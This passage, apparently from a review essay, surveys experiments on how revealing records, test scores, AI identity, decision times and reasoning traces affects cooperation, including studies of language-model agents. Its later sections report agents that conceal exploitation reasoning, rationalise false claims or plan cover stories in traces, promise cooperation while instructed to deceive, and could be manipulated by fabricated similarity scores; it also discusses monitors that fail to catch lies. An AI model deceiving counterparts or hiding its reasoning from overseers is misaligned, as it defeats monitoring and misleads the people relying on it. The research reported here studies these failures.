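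The result may also depend on how easily observers can interpret the record. Kirchsteiger and colleagues contrast it with two experiments by Kamei in which both players moved at the same time and letting people hide their identity or last action undermined the benefit of disclosure. A player who defects in such a game may be selfish, or may be a conditional cooperator who expected to be cheated, so observers have less reason to hold the defection against that player.

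Records also helped first players find people to exploit. First players entered more often but cooperated less when the second player had a record of cooperating even after a defection. They apparently saw that they could enter, defect and collect 20 points. Revealing one's type therefore helps a conditional cooperator but may hurt an unconditional one.

### Revealed intelligence scores

Records of past choices are direct evidence of what a player is likely to do. Players may also learn something only loosely connected with cooperation and trust each other less because of it. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2023) had students in Germany take a Raven test, a common measure of reasoning ability with 36 visual patterns to complete. The students then played repeated games with changing partners. In some sessions, each player's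 screen showed their own score and a range containing their partner's.

The 100 students who played a prisoner's dilemma had a strong incentive to cooperate. Each earned 48 points in a round if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. A player who defected on a cooperator earned 50, gaining only 2 points while risking 23 in every later round. Each round had a 75% chance of being followed by another. Under these conditions, players who know nothing about each other usually end up cooperating almost all the time.

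Showing the scores reduced cooperation in the opening rounds of these games by about 12 percentage points. The reduction was larger when the two scores were further apart, and it came mainly from players who could see that they had the higher score. Players with the lower score opened with cooperation slightly less often, but an analysis of their strategies over whole games suggests that they became more trusting. In opening rounds, the lower scorer in a pair earned about 2.3 points less than without disclosure, while the higher scorer's earnings did not change significantly.

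Lambrecht and colleagues suggest that higher scorers doubted whether their partners would see the long-term value of cooperating. Earlier research links test scores to cooperation in repeated games, so the doubt may have had some basis. But in the sessions without disclosure, where the payoffs and the mix of people were comparable, the same kinds of pairs cooperated more. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only six sessions of the dilemma.

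The same information also affected bargaining over who gets their way. In a repeated battle of the sexes where players earned 48 from their favourite outcome and 25 from the other, higher scorers insisted on their favourite more often once they knew they had the higher score. They didn't get it more often, but their partners got theirs less often, so more rounds ended with both players earning nothing. When the less favoured outcome paid only 12, disclosure no longer significantly disrupted coordination. Lambrecht and colleagues think that lower scorers had too much to lose by giving in, and that higher scorers realised this.

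### Admitting to being a machine

Labelling a player as a bot can reduce cooperation even if the label contains no information about the player's ability. In 2019, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues reported what they called a trade-off between transparency and efficiency. People who played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a bot cooperated more when they thought it was a person than when they knew it was a bot. Disclosure therefore removed an advantage the bot had gained through its behaviour. Those bots predate today's language models, but researchers have since found the same reluctance to cooperate, often called the machine penalty, with newer systems.

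*Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024) reports that 62% of participants in a trust game trusted an AI, compared with 73% who trusted a person. The published version, *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, found that people who knew an AI was deciding for the other side made choices that reduced payoffs in all five games. When people did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI, expected payoffs were no lower than in games between people.

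People might cooperate less with machines because they expect less cooperation from them, or because they feel less bad about exploiting them. In the earlier threshold, the first could lower the expected chance of cooperation, and the second could lower the felt loss. The 2024 study supports the first explanation, since participants rated AI as slightly less trustworthy and cooperative than people (2.08 against 2.25 on a scale from 0 to 4). *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* points to the second. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, 49% of American participants cooperated with a person and 36% with an AI, although they expected about the same cooperation from both. Japanese participants cooperated at nearly the same rate with people (41%) and with AI (42%). The American difference is only just significant, even on a one-sided test, which checks only for a drop.

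The penalty also seems to depend on how the machine behaves. In an experiment with 1,152 people, *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* gave language-model agents selfish, cooperative or fair personas and let them exchange messages with people before social dilemmas. Only the fair agents drew as much cooperation as human partners did, even though, like people, they sometimes broke their promises. The cooperative agents drew less despite their complete generosity, which recalls how Kirchsteiger's first players treated partners who cooperated whatever happened.

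*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) found that the group's behaviour predicted how much people cooperated, while believing that one member was an AI made no clear difference. However, participants saw only anonymous totals for the group, so they could not single out the AI's choices. The evidence since 2019 supports a machine penalty in some settings, but not the claim that disclosing an AI agent always makes its partner cooperate less.

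### Telling language models how similar they are

Unlike human strangers, two AI agents may run on the same model. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models behave when told how similar their counterpart is. Each model played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which both players earned 2 points if they cooperated and 1 if they defected, while a lone defector earned 3 and a lone cooperator 0. The prompt told the model to maximise its own points. It also stated how similar the other agent's decision-making was to the model's own, as a percentage, and that the other agent had the same information. The percentage ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, and each model answered ten times at each level.

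When the prompt did not mention similarity, eight of the nine models almost always defected. The exception was the older GPT-4o, which mixed the two choices under all conditions. Similarity scores had very different effects on the other eight:

| Model | Response to higher similarity scores |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | From always defecting at 0% to always cooperating, from somewhere between 60% and 80% upwards |
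| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperation peaked at 70% when the score was 80%, then fell to zero |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Always defected |

Many of the models' reasoning traces contain a calculation that explains the switch. Suppose the counterpart makes the same choice as the model with probability *s*, and otherwise cooperates with some fixed probability *p*. The expected payoffs are

cooperate: 2*s* + (1 − *s*)2*p*

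defect: *s* + (1 − *s*)(1 + 2*p*).

Cooperating is better by 2*s* − 1, which is positive whenever *s* is above 1/2, whatever *p* is. The models also responded to changes in the payoffs much as this calculation predicts. When Kundu and colleagues raised the reward for mutual cooperation to 5 or 10 points, the thresholds dropped to 20% and 10%, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma almost always cooperated once scores reached 10–30%.

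Decision theorists have long disputed whether this calculation is sound. Evidential decision theorists accept it because the model's choice to cooperate is evidence that a similar agent will cooperate, even though it doesn't cause that agent to do so. Causal decision theorists reply that the model can't influence the counterpart's choice, and that defecting earns more whatever the counterpart does. GPT-5.4 mini's traces use the causal argument even at 100% similarity, and end with the conclusion that two identical reasoners will both defect.

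A similarity score doesn't sort agents by type, because it doesn't measure what a conditional cooperator wants to know, whether the counterpart is willing to cooperate. Two selfish agents can be perfectly similar. Kundu and colleagues found self-interest as a consideration in the traces of every model they analysed, while concern for the joint payoff was mostly absent.

The effect is also fragile. In a public goods game with two other players, DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Claude stopped contributing. This may be partly because a similarity score of 50% for each of the others leaves only a 25% chance that both will make the same choice as the model. When the prompt described the agents as a certain percentage "different" instead of similar, Gemma cooperated only if the difference was zero, and Claude always defected. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated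 when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

### Would a false score work as well?

Some models can be misled by a meaningless score. The scores in the first experiment were all invented, so the models were already responding to numbers that measured nothing. Kundu and colleagues then told five of the models where the score supposedly came from. The ten sources included exam questions, moral dilemmas, a personality test, a set of similar prisoner's dilemmas, and sequences of random coin tosses and die rolls. Gemini and Claude cooperated in response to the random score, which a sensible player would ignore. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognised it as noise, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when it reached 100%. GPT-5.4 mini avoided being misled only because it ignored every score.

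An agent that could supply its own score could therefore cheat by claiming to be 90% similar to a Gemini agent and then defecting, which would earn it 3 points while the Gemini agent earned nothing. Kundu and colleagues did not test this attack, but they warn that someone could use fabricated scores to manipulate deployed agents, and they advise against using unverifiable scores.

Verification would not fully solve the problem, because a genuine score can measure the wrong thing. Kundu and colleagues also calculated real similarity scores by comparing the five models' answers on four of the tests, and let the models play each other with those scores. Average payoffs ranged from 1.02 points, barely above mutual defection, when the scores came from exam questions, to 1.73 when they came from moral dilemmas. When the models instead read each other's answers and reasoning on the exam questions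 and judged their similarity themselves, the average rose to 1.62, although their answers seldom matched.

Apart from the scores based on matching exam answers, every pair of models scored between 62% and 99% for similarity. The models included GPT-5.4 mini, which had defected at every level of similarity in the first experiment, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma, which had cooperated when similarity was high. An accurate score for general similarity could lead a model to cooperate with a counterpart that was going to defect.

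## Watching how a person reaches a decision

A record of past choices shows that somebody cooperated, but not how close they came to refusing. Suppose an author asks two colleagues to proofread a paper. One agrees at once, and the other agrees after asking how many pages it has. The second might have refused a longer paper, so the author has less reason to count on them next time. Watching people decide can reveal something about their type that the choice doesn't. It can also reveal things they would rather hide, such as how much a buyer wants what a seller is offering.

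### Cooperating without looking at the cost

Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, modelled the proofreading problem as an "envelope game". Each round has four steps:

1. Chance determines how much the first player could gain by defecting. This temptation is usually low but occasionally high, and a sealed envelope contains the amount.
2. The first player opens the envelope or leaves it closed.
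3. The first player cooperates or defects.
4. The second player, who has seen both choices, ends the relationship or continues it. If they continue, there is a fixed chance of another round.

Suppose the first player earns 1 point per round by cooperating. Defecting earns 2 points in 90% of rounds, when the temptation is low, and 12 points in the other 10%. The second player gains 1 point when the first cooperates and loses 12 when the first defects. If the second player always continues, each round has an 80% chance of leading to another. The relationship then lasts five rounds on average, so the first player earns an average of 5 points by always cooperating.

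A first player who opens the envelope and finds the high temptation can take 12 points now or cooperate for an expected 5, so they will defect. With the envelope closed, defecting is worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12 = 3 points on average, so cooperating is better.

More generally, let *a* be the first player's payoff from cooperating and *w* the chance of another round. Let *p* be the chance of a low temptation, and *c*<sub>L</sub> and *c*<sub>H</sub> the payoffs from defecting when the temptation is low and high. Cooperating without looking is an equilibrium, with a second player who leaves if the first one looks, when

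*a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *pc*<sub>L</sub> + (1 − *p*)*c*<sub>H</sub>.

If the second player tolerates looking and leaves only after a defection, the first player will always cooperate only when

*a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *c*<sub>H</sub>.

The example satisfies the first condition but not the second, so cooperation can last only if the envelope stays closed.

The second player does better to leave a player who looks, even one who then cooperates, because looking is a sign of a defection to come. A player who means to cooperate whatever the temptation has no use for the information in the envelope. In the example, if the second player tolerates looking, the first does best by cooperating when the temptation is low and defecting when it is high. This earns the first player 7.5 points over the relationship, compared with 5 for always cooperating. The second player loses about 1.1 points on average, because one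 defection takes away more than nine cooperative rounds add.

This suspicion isn't necessary in every relationship. If the chance of another round were 95%, the relationship would be worth 20 points and the first player would cooperate even after seeing the 12. If the second player lost only 5 points from a defection, they would still gain overall from a partner who sometimes defected. Hoffman and colleagues think the model explains why people dislike friends who keep track of favours but don't mind a calculating business partner who has too much to lose by cheating.

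People don't have to work any of this out consciously. Hoffman and colleagues also simulated populations that began with random mixtures of strategies, and in which more successful strategies spread. Some populations settled on cooperation without looking. Others settled on cooperation in which nobody minded looking, or on constant defection, with second players leaving almost at once.

The model assumes that nobody can look inside the envelope while appearing not to. Hoffman and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that hesitating or asking questions gives people away. If a player could open the envelope in secret, seeing it closed would no longer reassure anyone.

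### Are people who don't check the cost more trustworthy?

Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, tested the idea in two experiments. Participants could pay to help somebody else. They then played a trust game in which an observer decided how much money to send them. In the first experiment, participants counted as calculating if they chose to see the exact cost of helping before deciding. In the second, they counted as more calculating the longer they spent considering the cost.

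In both experiments, participants were more likely to help without calculating when an observer would find out how they had decided. Observers trusted uncalculating helpers more than calculating ones, and the uncalculating helpers were in fact more trustworthy.

One of these results later failed to replicate. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, retested one central finding from each of 26 papers. The original finding from Jordan's group came from 735 people. The replication, with 1,826 people, found no statistically significant effect in the same direction, and its estimate was significantly smaller than the original. That sample gave a 90% chance of detecting an effect two-thirds the original size. This was one of 12 failed replications in the project, and the average effect across the 12 was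 about 3% of the original average.

Holzmeister and colleagues caution that a failed replication counts only against the finding they repeated, not against the rest of the paper. Engeler and Raihani (2024) ran a larger retest that covers more of the claims, reported in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*. They recruited 1,306 pairs of people in the UK for an online version of the first experiment. The potential helpers read about somebody who had entrusted 10p to a stranger and got nothing back. They could use some of their own 10p to give this victim 15p. They knew that helping would cost between nothing and 10p, and they could check the exact cost, which was always 5p, before deciding.

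Among potential helpers, 78% checked when observers would not find out whether they had, compared with 69% when observers would find out. This supports the original claim that people calculate less when others can see them doing it. The table shows how the observers and helpers then treated each other.

| | Helper did not check | Helper checked |
|---|---|---|
| Share of their money that observers sent | 63.4% | 60.6% |
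| Share sent by observers who understood the game best | 68.3% | 62.7% |
| Share of the money received that helpers returned | 48.7% | 43.5% |

The difference in what helpers returned is very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < 0.001). The evidence that observers recognised this difference is weaker. Among all observers, the gap in trust was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.13), although a Bayesian analysis planned in advance favoured a real difference. The gap was just significant (*p* = 0.04) among observers who answered at least seven of eight comprehension questions correctly.

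The information also had little practical value to observers. Because the experimenters tripled whatever observers sent, each penny brought back 1.31p on average from a helper who had checked and 1.46p from one who had not. An observer who wanted only to maximise average earnings should have sent everything to either kind of helper.

In the envelope game, a player who leaves the envelope closed can't tell which rounds carry a large temptation, so their ignorance directly protects the partner. In these experiments, the unknown cost was the cost of helping someone else before the trust game, so not knowing it didn't stop helpers from keeping the observer's money. Not checking the cost could reassure an observer only as evidence of what kind of person the helper was.

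That evidence may be weaker when people know that others can see whether they check. When checking was visible, 31% of potential helpers did not check, compared with 22% when it was hidden. If visibility never makes anyone more likely to check, about three in ten of those who didn't check in public would have checked in private. The figures for money returned combine both groups, so they don't show whether people who didn't check in public were as trustworthy as those who didn't check in private.

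Observers seem to discount generosity that might be for show. In Gambetta and Przepiorka's *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness* (2014), people chose a generous or a stingy way to divide some money, and only some of them knew that a trust game would follow. A generous choice won more trust if the person had not known about the game and the experimenters reliably revealed the choice, and less if it might have been strategic or if the person reported it themselves and could have been lying. People who had chosen the stingy split lied when they could, and then proved untrustworthy.

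What a person is deciding also matters. Engeler and Raihani ran another version in which participants could pay to punish the stranger who had kept the money. Observers sent 48.8% of their money to punishers who had not checked the cost and 51.5% to those who had, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One possible reason is that acting without checking the cost seems less admirable when the act harms somebody.

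In the envelope game, partners should worry only about people who consider their own cost of helping, not those who check how much their help will benefit someone else. Engeler and Raihani tested this by telling participants what helping would cost and letting them check how much the victim would gain. Observers sent 1.6 percentage points more to helpers who didn't check than to those who did. When helpers could check their own cost instead, the gap was 2.8 points. Neither gap is statistically significant for observers as a whole, so it is unclear whether they distinguish between the two kinds of checking.

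### Why close decisions take longer

The second experiment by Jordan's group treated a slow decision as a calculating one, but people also slow down when they find two options about equally attractive. Psychologists explain this with models of evidence accumulation, the best known of which is the drift-diffusion model. While considering an offer, a person forms a series of noisy impressions of whether it is worth taking, and answers when the balance of these impressions reaches a threshold for yes or for no. If the offer is terrible, nearly every impression favours refusing, so the person soon reaches the threshold for no. If they are almost indifferent, the impressions tend to cancel out and the answer takes longer.

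In a review of research on cooperation, Evans and Rand (2018) conclude that the time people take to decide mainly reflects how conflicted they feel about the choice, rather than whether they used intuition or deliberation. Very generous and very selfish choices can therefore both be quick. Observers still judge people by how fast they cooperate, and use decision speed to predict whether someone will cooperate.

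Deciding quickly also doesn't appear to make people more cooperative. Hoffman and colleagues cite evidence that people cooperate more when they decide rapidly, including a 2012 experiment by Rand, Greene and Nowak. A later *Registered Replication Report* reproduced a difference of about 10 percentage points only when it excluded participants who had disobeyed the time limits. Excluding them may have left different kinds of people in the two groups. With everyone included, the results are consistent with time pressure having no effect.

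If a slow decision is a sign of a close one, someone who is slow to agree to help may have nearly refused. Likewise, a buyer who is slow to reject a price may have nearly accepted it, which is useful for the seller to know.

### What a slow rejection tells the seller

Konovalov and Krajbich (2023), in *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings*, describe two buyers who reject a price of $30 because they hope for a better second offer. One values the good at $50 and the other at $35. The first gives up a gain of $20 and the second a gain of $5, so the first should find rejecting harder and will tend to be slower. A seller who notices how long a buyer takes learns something about the buyer's reservation price without the buyer stating it.

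Their experiments used a game in which a seller makes a buyer an offer. If the buyer rejects it, the seller makes a second and final offer, but the delay shrinks any gains from it by 20%. Suppose buyers' values are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and the good is worth nothing to the seller. In the theoretical equilibrium, the seller first asks for 45, and buyers who value the good at more than 75 accept. If the buyer rejects that offer, the seller then asks for 37.5.

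Now suppose the seller can tell from the speed of the rejection whether a remaining buyer's value is above or below 50, and buyers don't know this. The seller does best by asking the slow buyers for 50 and the fast ones for 25. The table gives the average result for buyers who rejected the first offer, after the reduction for delay.

| | Speed hidden | Speed visible |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers who accept the second offer | 50% | 67% |
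| Seller earns | 15.0 | 20.0 |
| Buyer earns | 7.5 | 6.7 |
| Joint gains | 22.5 | 26.7 |

The seller charges the most eager buyers more, but can also sell to buyers for whom a price of 37.5 was too high. Joint gains rise even though buyers as a group lose.

In the laboratory, people's timing revealed their values. Buyers rejected bad offers quickly and good ones slowly, so a buyer who valued the item at 50 would on average reject a price of 40 faster than a buyer who valued it at 60. In one experiment, Konovalov and Krajbich showed sellers the buyer's response time before the second offer. Nobody told the sellers how to use it, but they cut their prices less after slow rejections.

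Buyers rejected offers faster when they knew that sellers could see their response times, but those times still reflected how good the offer was. Rushing also leads to more mistakes. A hurried buyer may reject a price they should have accepted, or accept one they should have rejected. Response times are therefore not cheap talk, even though people can partly control them.

In another experiment, whether players used response times depended largely on whether their attention was drawn to them. Pairs first bargained without seeing each other's timing, then read one new line in the instructions saying that the seller would see the buyer's decision in real time. Sellers again used the information, and buyers again sped up. But when timing was visible from the beginning, there was little sign that either side used it. Konovalov and Krajbich think these players didn't notice it. In a separate survey,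 nearly half of respondents said they pay attention to response times when they bargain.

### Visible timing on eBay and in supply chains

*Deliberation during online bargaining reveals strategic information* (2025) found the same pattern on eBay, where buyers and sellers took hours longer to accept bad offers and to reject good ones. They may take hours or days to answer, and much of that time could be unrelated to the offer. But an experiment on the site gave nearly the same results as existing records, which indicates that the size of the offer caused the delays.

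The pattern was only half as strong for rejections as for acceptances. That limits what a buyer can learn, because an acceptance ends the bargaining and the buyer can use the information only after a rejection. A slow rejection suggests that the seller was tempted and might accept slightly more, but buyers were less likely to make a counteroffer after a slow rejection than after a fast one. They may have taken the delay for lack of interest. If so, the sellers' timing didn't expose them to exploitation, but some pairs may have missed a deal that both would have accepted.

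*The Value of Response Time Information in Supply Chain Bargaining*, by Chen, Zhao and Thonemann, reports two laboratory experiments in which visible timing had a clearer effect. A retailer proposed wholesale prices over several rounds to a supplier, who accepted or rejected each one. Only the supplier knew the production cost. In some sessions, the retailer could also see how long the supplier took to respond.

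Retailers who could see response times opened with lower offers and paid lower prices. Their profits rose and the suppliers' fell, but the two sides together earned more, as in the example of the seller who can tell slow buyers from fast ones. Retailers made their opening offers before the supplier had responded to anything in that negotiation, so they were not just reacting to slow answers. They may have started low because they expected the supplier's speed to show them how much they needed to raise their offers.

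### Who wants to be watched

A trustworthy helper benefits when others can see that they helped without weighing what they might lose, and the observer benefits from finding a better partner. But in bargaining, the person who reveals information tends to end up worse off. The suppliers earned less even though joint gains rose, so measuring only joint gains would hide their loss.

People deciding whether to help or punish have a reason to appear decisive when they know others are watching. Potential helpers in Engeler and Raihani's study checked the cost of helping less often when observers could see them check, and people deciding whether to punish took about 8% less time when observers could see how long they took. Buyers in Konovalov and Krajbich's study also hurried, although they were trying to seem uninterested in a deal rather than committed to a partner.

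Such behaviour remains partly informative because imitating it can leave the imitator worse off. Someone who helps without checking may give up more than they would have agreed to, and a buyer who rushes may make a bad choice. People avoid both risks if they can think out of sight and show the other side something else, which is also a possibility when an AI agent displays a reasoning trace. An online seller could hide their hesitation without faking a quick decision, by thinking for as long as they like and sending every answer exactly a day after the offer. The delay would then reveal nothing about how tempted they had been.

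## Showing an AI agent's reasoning to its counterpart

A buyer's response time shows only how hard a decision was. Many language models leave a much fuller record because they write a reasoning trace before they act. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a model might use the trace to review the other player's past moves, guess their strategy, compare the payoffs and make a choice. Each part of the trace can affect everything the model writes after it, including the choice, but the trace may leave out other things that affect the choice.

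An agent's reasoning trace goes to the developer who runs the agent, so the counterpart normally can't read it. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) collected traces from Anthropic's and Google's models through the companies' APIs. Sometimes even the developer gets only a summary. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) had the full trace for GLM 5.3 but at most a summary for the closed models.

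A developer could forward the agent's reasoning trace to the counterpart, but could also edit it first or make one up. The company that hosts the model could prevent this by digitally signing what the model wrote. The counterpart would then know that the model wrote the trace, but not whether the trace reflects how the model reached its decision.

Showing an agent's reasoning trace to its counterpart is likely to help only if three conditions hold. The trace must predict what the agent will do. It must remain truthful even when the agent stands to gain or lose from what others read in it. It must not reveal private information that the counterpart could use against the agent.

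### Does the trace predict the choice?

A trace is of little use to a counterpart if the model has already chosen and is only writing a justification. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) studied this in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, using a 14-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1. The model played 250 repeated dilemmas of 30 rounds each, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, against one of five fixed strategies that the prompt didn't name. The researchers cut each trace off after every sentence and asked the model, in multiple-choice form, what kind of opponent it faced and whether it would cooperate or defect. The probabilities of the answers show how the model's beliefs and plans changed as the trace grew.

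| Opponent | Identified correctly, before and after reasoning | Probability of the best move, before and after reasoning | Point in the trace where the belief settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 91% → 96% | 34% → 94% | 29% |
| Always cooperates | 2% → 88% | 27% → 83% | 40% |
| Random | 0% → 26% | 32% → 87% | 67% |
| Grim | 10% → 21% | 41% → 88% | 82% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% → 51% | 71% → 35% | 88% |

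The model usually formed its belief about the opponent before it settled on a move. For all five opponents, changes in the belief predicted later changes in the planned move better than the reverse. The planned move typically didn't settle until 98% of the way through the reasoning trace. A counterpart that read the first half would often learn what the model thought of it, but would need to read nearly the whole trace to learn the model's move.

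If each agent waits to read the other's finished trace before completing its own, neither can finish. At least one of them has to decide without knowing the other's conclusion.

Reasoning affected the model's choices in these games, though not always for the better. Cooperating is the best reply to tit-for-tat, but the model became half as likely to cooperate after reasoning. In 95% of the tit-for-tat rounds where it ended up misjudging its opponent, it had judged it correctly earlier in the trace. Defecting is the best reply to an opponent that always cooperates, and in those games better understanding led the model to exploit its opponent. In one of them, it cooperated for seven rounds, then defected in the remaining 23.

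Other research has found traces that have less effect on the model's answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models can keep writing long after their answer is fixed, but also that a trace tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) similarly links the trace's causal role to the task's difficulty. Working out a strategy from ten rounds of history is fairly hard for a small model. A one-shot prisoner's dilemma is much easier, and a large model may have settled on defection before it writes anything.

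### Reasons missing from the trace

A trace can predict the choice and still leave out some of what produced it. *Tracking Representations* also used the model's internal activity to estimate which words it was likely to produce. In 74% of rounds, words about exploitation were among the top 20 candidates at some point but never appeared in the trace. The same was true of words about punishment in 71% of rounds. This test is loose, because a word can be a candidate without affecting the choice.

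A model's choices can also reveal influences that its reasoning traces don't clearly state. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, GLM 5.3 differed noticeably from other models in whether it gave preferred tasks to a counterpart associated with video games, but its traces did not clearly connect these choices to what it knew about the counterpart. The study recommends inferring a model's preferences from its choices as well as reading its traces.

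Models make the same kind of omission in simpler tests. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an experiment in which reordering the options in multiple-choice questions cut accuracy by up to 36%, but the models' explanations never mentioned the order. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, earlier work found that reasoning models that rely on a hint acknowledge it less than 20% of the time.

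Unfaithfulness matters more to a counterpart when the agent's reasoning gives no warning of it. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined what models wrote when they had to stick to a source document and often did not. In 65% of its traces, Claude Sonnet argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o's main failure was to depart from the source without saying so. DeepSeek-V3 was the most faithful of the three. Claude's traces may worry a safety monitor because they make disobedience look responsible. But for a counterpart who only wants to predict the next move, they are more useful than traces like GPT-4o's that don't mention the departure.

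Rationalisation is a bigger problem when the counterpart wants to know whether a statement is true. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents had to keep a reason confidential while explaining a choice of task to others. In the main experiment, 20 agents acknowledged in their traces that a claim was false but made it anyway. Of these, 18 argued the doubt away before sending the claim, and 12 ended up treating the claim as true. Someone who read only the end of such a trace could easily think the agent was honest. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) includes one trace in which the model openly plans a cover story and another in which it describes a similar concealment as offering a different perspective.

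An agent instructed to deceive may show even fewer signs of it in its reasoning. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) gave copies of Google's Gemma 3 hidden instructions to be neutral, benevolent or deceptive. The agents exchanged messages in a repeated dilemma where one move in ten was switched to its opposite. The deceptive agents usually promised to cooperate and then chose to defect, but occasionally they meant to keep the promise and an error reversed their move. Given one lie and one sincere promise, a classifier based on the words and word pairs in the agents' private reasoning picked out the lie 50% of the time, no better than guessing. A classifier based on the model's internal activity always picked out the lie.

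Both results are weaker than they look. The researchers recorded the agent's internal activity as it stated its choice, so detecting the choice there is unsurprising. The word-based classifier ignored sentence structure, and only 25 of the 1,261 promises it had to sort were sincere, so a careful reader might have done better.

### What a counterpart would read

Even if traces were perfectly faithful, their content would often discourage cooperation. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested six recent models on four one-shot games: a prisoner's dilemma, a trust game, a public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, in which each player gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other. All six defected throughout, regardless of size or whether they reasoned first.

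The models did cooperate when Tewolde and colleagues let them play repeatedly, see their partners' past behaviour, delegate their choice to a mediator, or sign contracts that attached payments to particular actions. Mediation and contracts worked best among capable models. Cooperation from repeated play fell sharply when the other players varied.

The models justified most of their decisions, including decisions to cooperate, at least partly by self-interest. Mediation shows how self-interest can favour cooperation. The study's dilemma has payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, but defects for a player who delegates alone. If the counterpart delegates, a player earns 2 by delegating and only 1 by defecting independently. If the counterpart defects independently, the player earns 1 either way. A selfish player therefore has good reason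 to delegate. A counterpart who didn't know the rules would learn little from reading that the model was maximising its own payoff, and would have to look for the model's conclusion.

Earlier models differed more from one another. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents play 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each agent had 20 tokens per round, and the researchers multiplied contributions by 1.6 before sharing them out. Agents could join a group whose members paid to reward or punish each other. In the table, high contributors are agents that gave at least 15 tokens, and free-riders are those that gave at most 5.

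| Model | Average contribution | High contributors | Free-riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 92% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 83% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 77% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 53% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 66% | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 11% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 0% | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 44% | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 24% | 69% |

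OpenAI's reasoning models had the five lowest averages. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that groups that cooperated successfully tended to give prosocial reasons, while failing groups tended to reason about their own payoff. However, o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning effort increased, while its earnings fell from 43.7 tokens per round at low effort to 37.0 at high effort. The prompt asked all the models to justify their decisions, so the reasons they gave may differ from what the reasoning models wrote while working towards an answer.

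The models in that study are now old, and CoopEval suggests that reasoning and non-reasoning models no longer differ in one-shot dilemmas, where both defect. But the two studies used different games, so the comparison is rough.

Some reasoning traces could provoke the behaviour that the agent is trying to avoid. In Chupilkin's game of attacking or waiting, agents never saw each other's reasoning. Some reasoned that attacking in the first period was the safer choice, and a counterpart that read this would have had a strong reason to attack too, even if it had planned to wait. Anthropic's Sonnet instead wrote that it would hold back to signal cooperation. This could have reassured a counterpart that would attack only out of caution, but it could also have shown an aggressive one that it was safe to attack. When agents could send messages, their private reasoning shifted to reassuring the counterpart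 and doing what they had said they would do.

### Why an honest trace can reduce cooperation

Reading that an agent will probably defect should make a conditional cooperator less willing to cooperate. The conditional cooperator in the earlier examples cooperates if the other player's chance of cooperating is at least 1/3. Suppose this player reads an agent's trace before choosing, while the agent learns nothing about the player. The trace correctly indicates the agent's choice 90% of the time. The table shows how likely the agent is to cooperate, given what the player has read, in two populations of agents.

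| Agents that cooperate | No trace | Trace points to cooperation | Trace points to defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| 20% | 20% | 69% | 3% |

Like visible types, honest reasoning traces reduce cooperation where players are already trusting and increase it where they aren't. When half of the agents cooperate, a player who sees no trace always cooperates, but one who reads traces cooperates only half the time, because half of the traces point to defection. When only a fifth of the agents cooperate, a player who sees no trace never cooperates, but one who reads traces does so 26% of the time.

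In the first population, cooperating less protects the player. A player who always cooperates earns 1.5 points on average, while one who follows the trace earns 2.05. Part of the gain comes from defecting against the few agents that cooperated even though their traces pointed to defection.

In both populations, the trace only has to be right more than two-thirds of the time to change the player's choice. A trace that does no better than guessing should have no effect. Every model in CoopEval defected in one-shot dilemmas, so accurate traces from those models would mostly confirm that cooperation was a bad idea.

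### When others react to the trace

In all the cases described so far, the counterpart could not read the agent's trace. A selfish agent that knows its counterpart will respond to the trace has the same reason to feign cooperation in it as in a message. Suppose again that a fifth of agents cooperate, and that all of these cooperators write cooperative traces. The conditional cooperator can believe such traces without expecting to lose by it only if no more than half of the defectors write them too.

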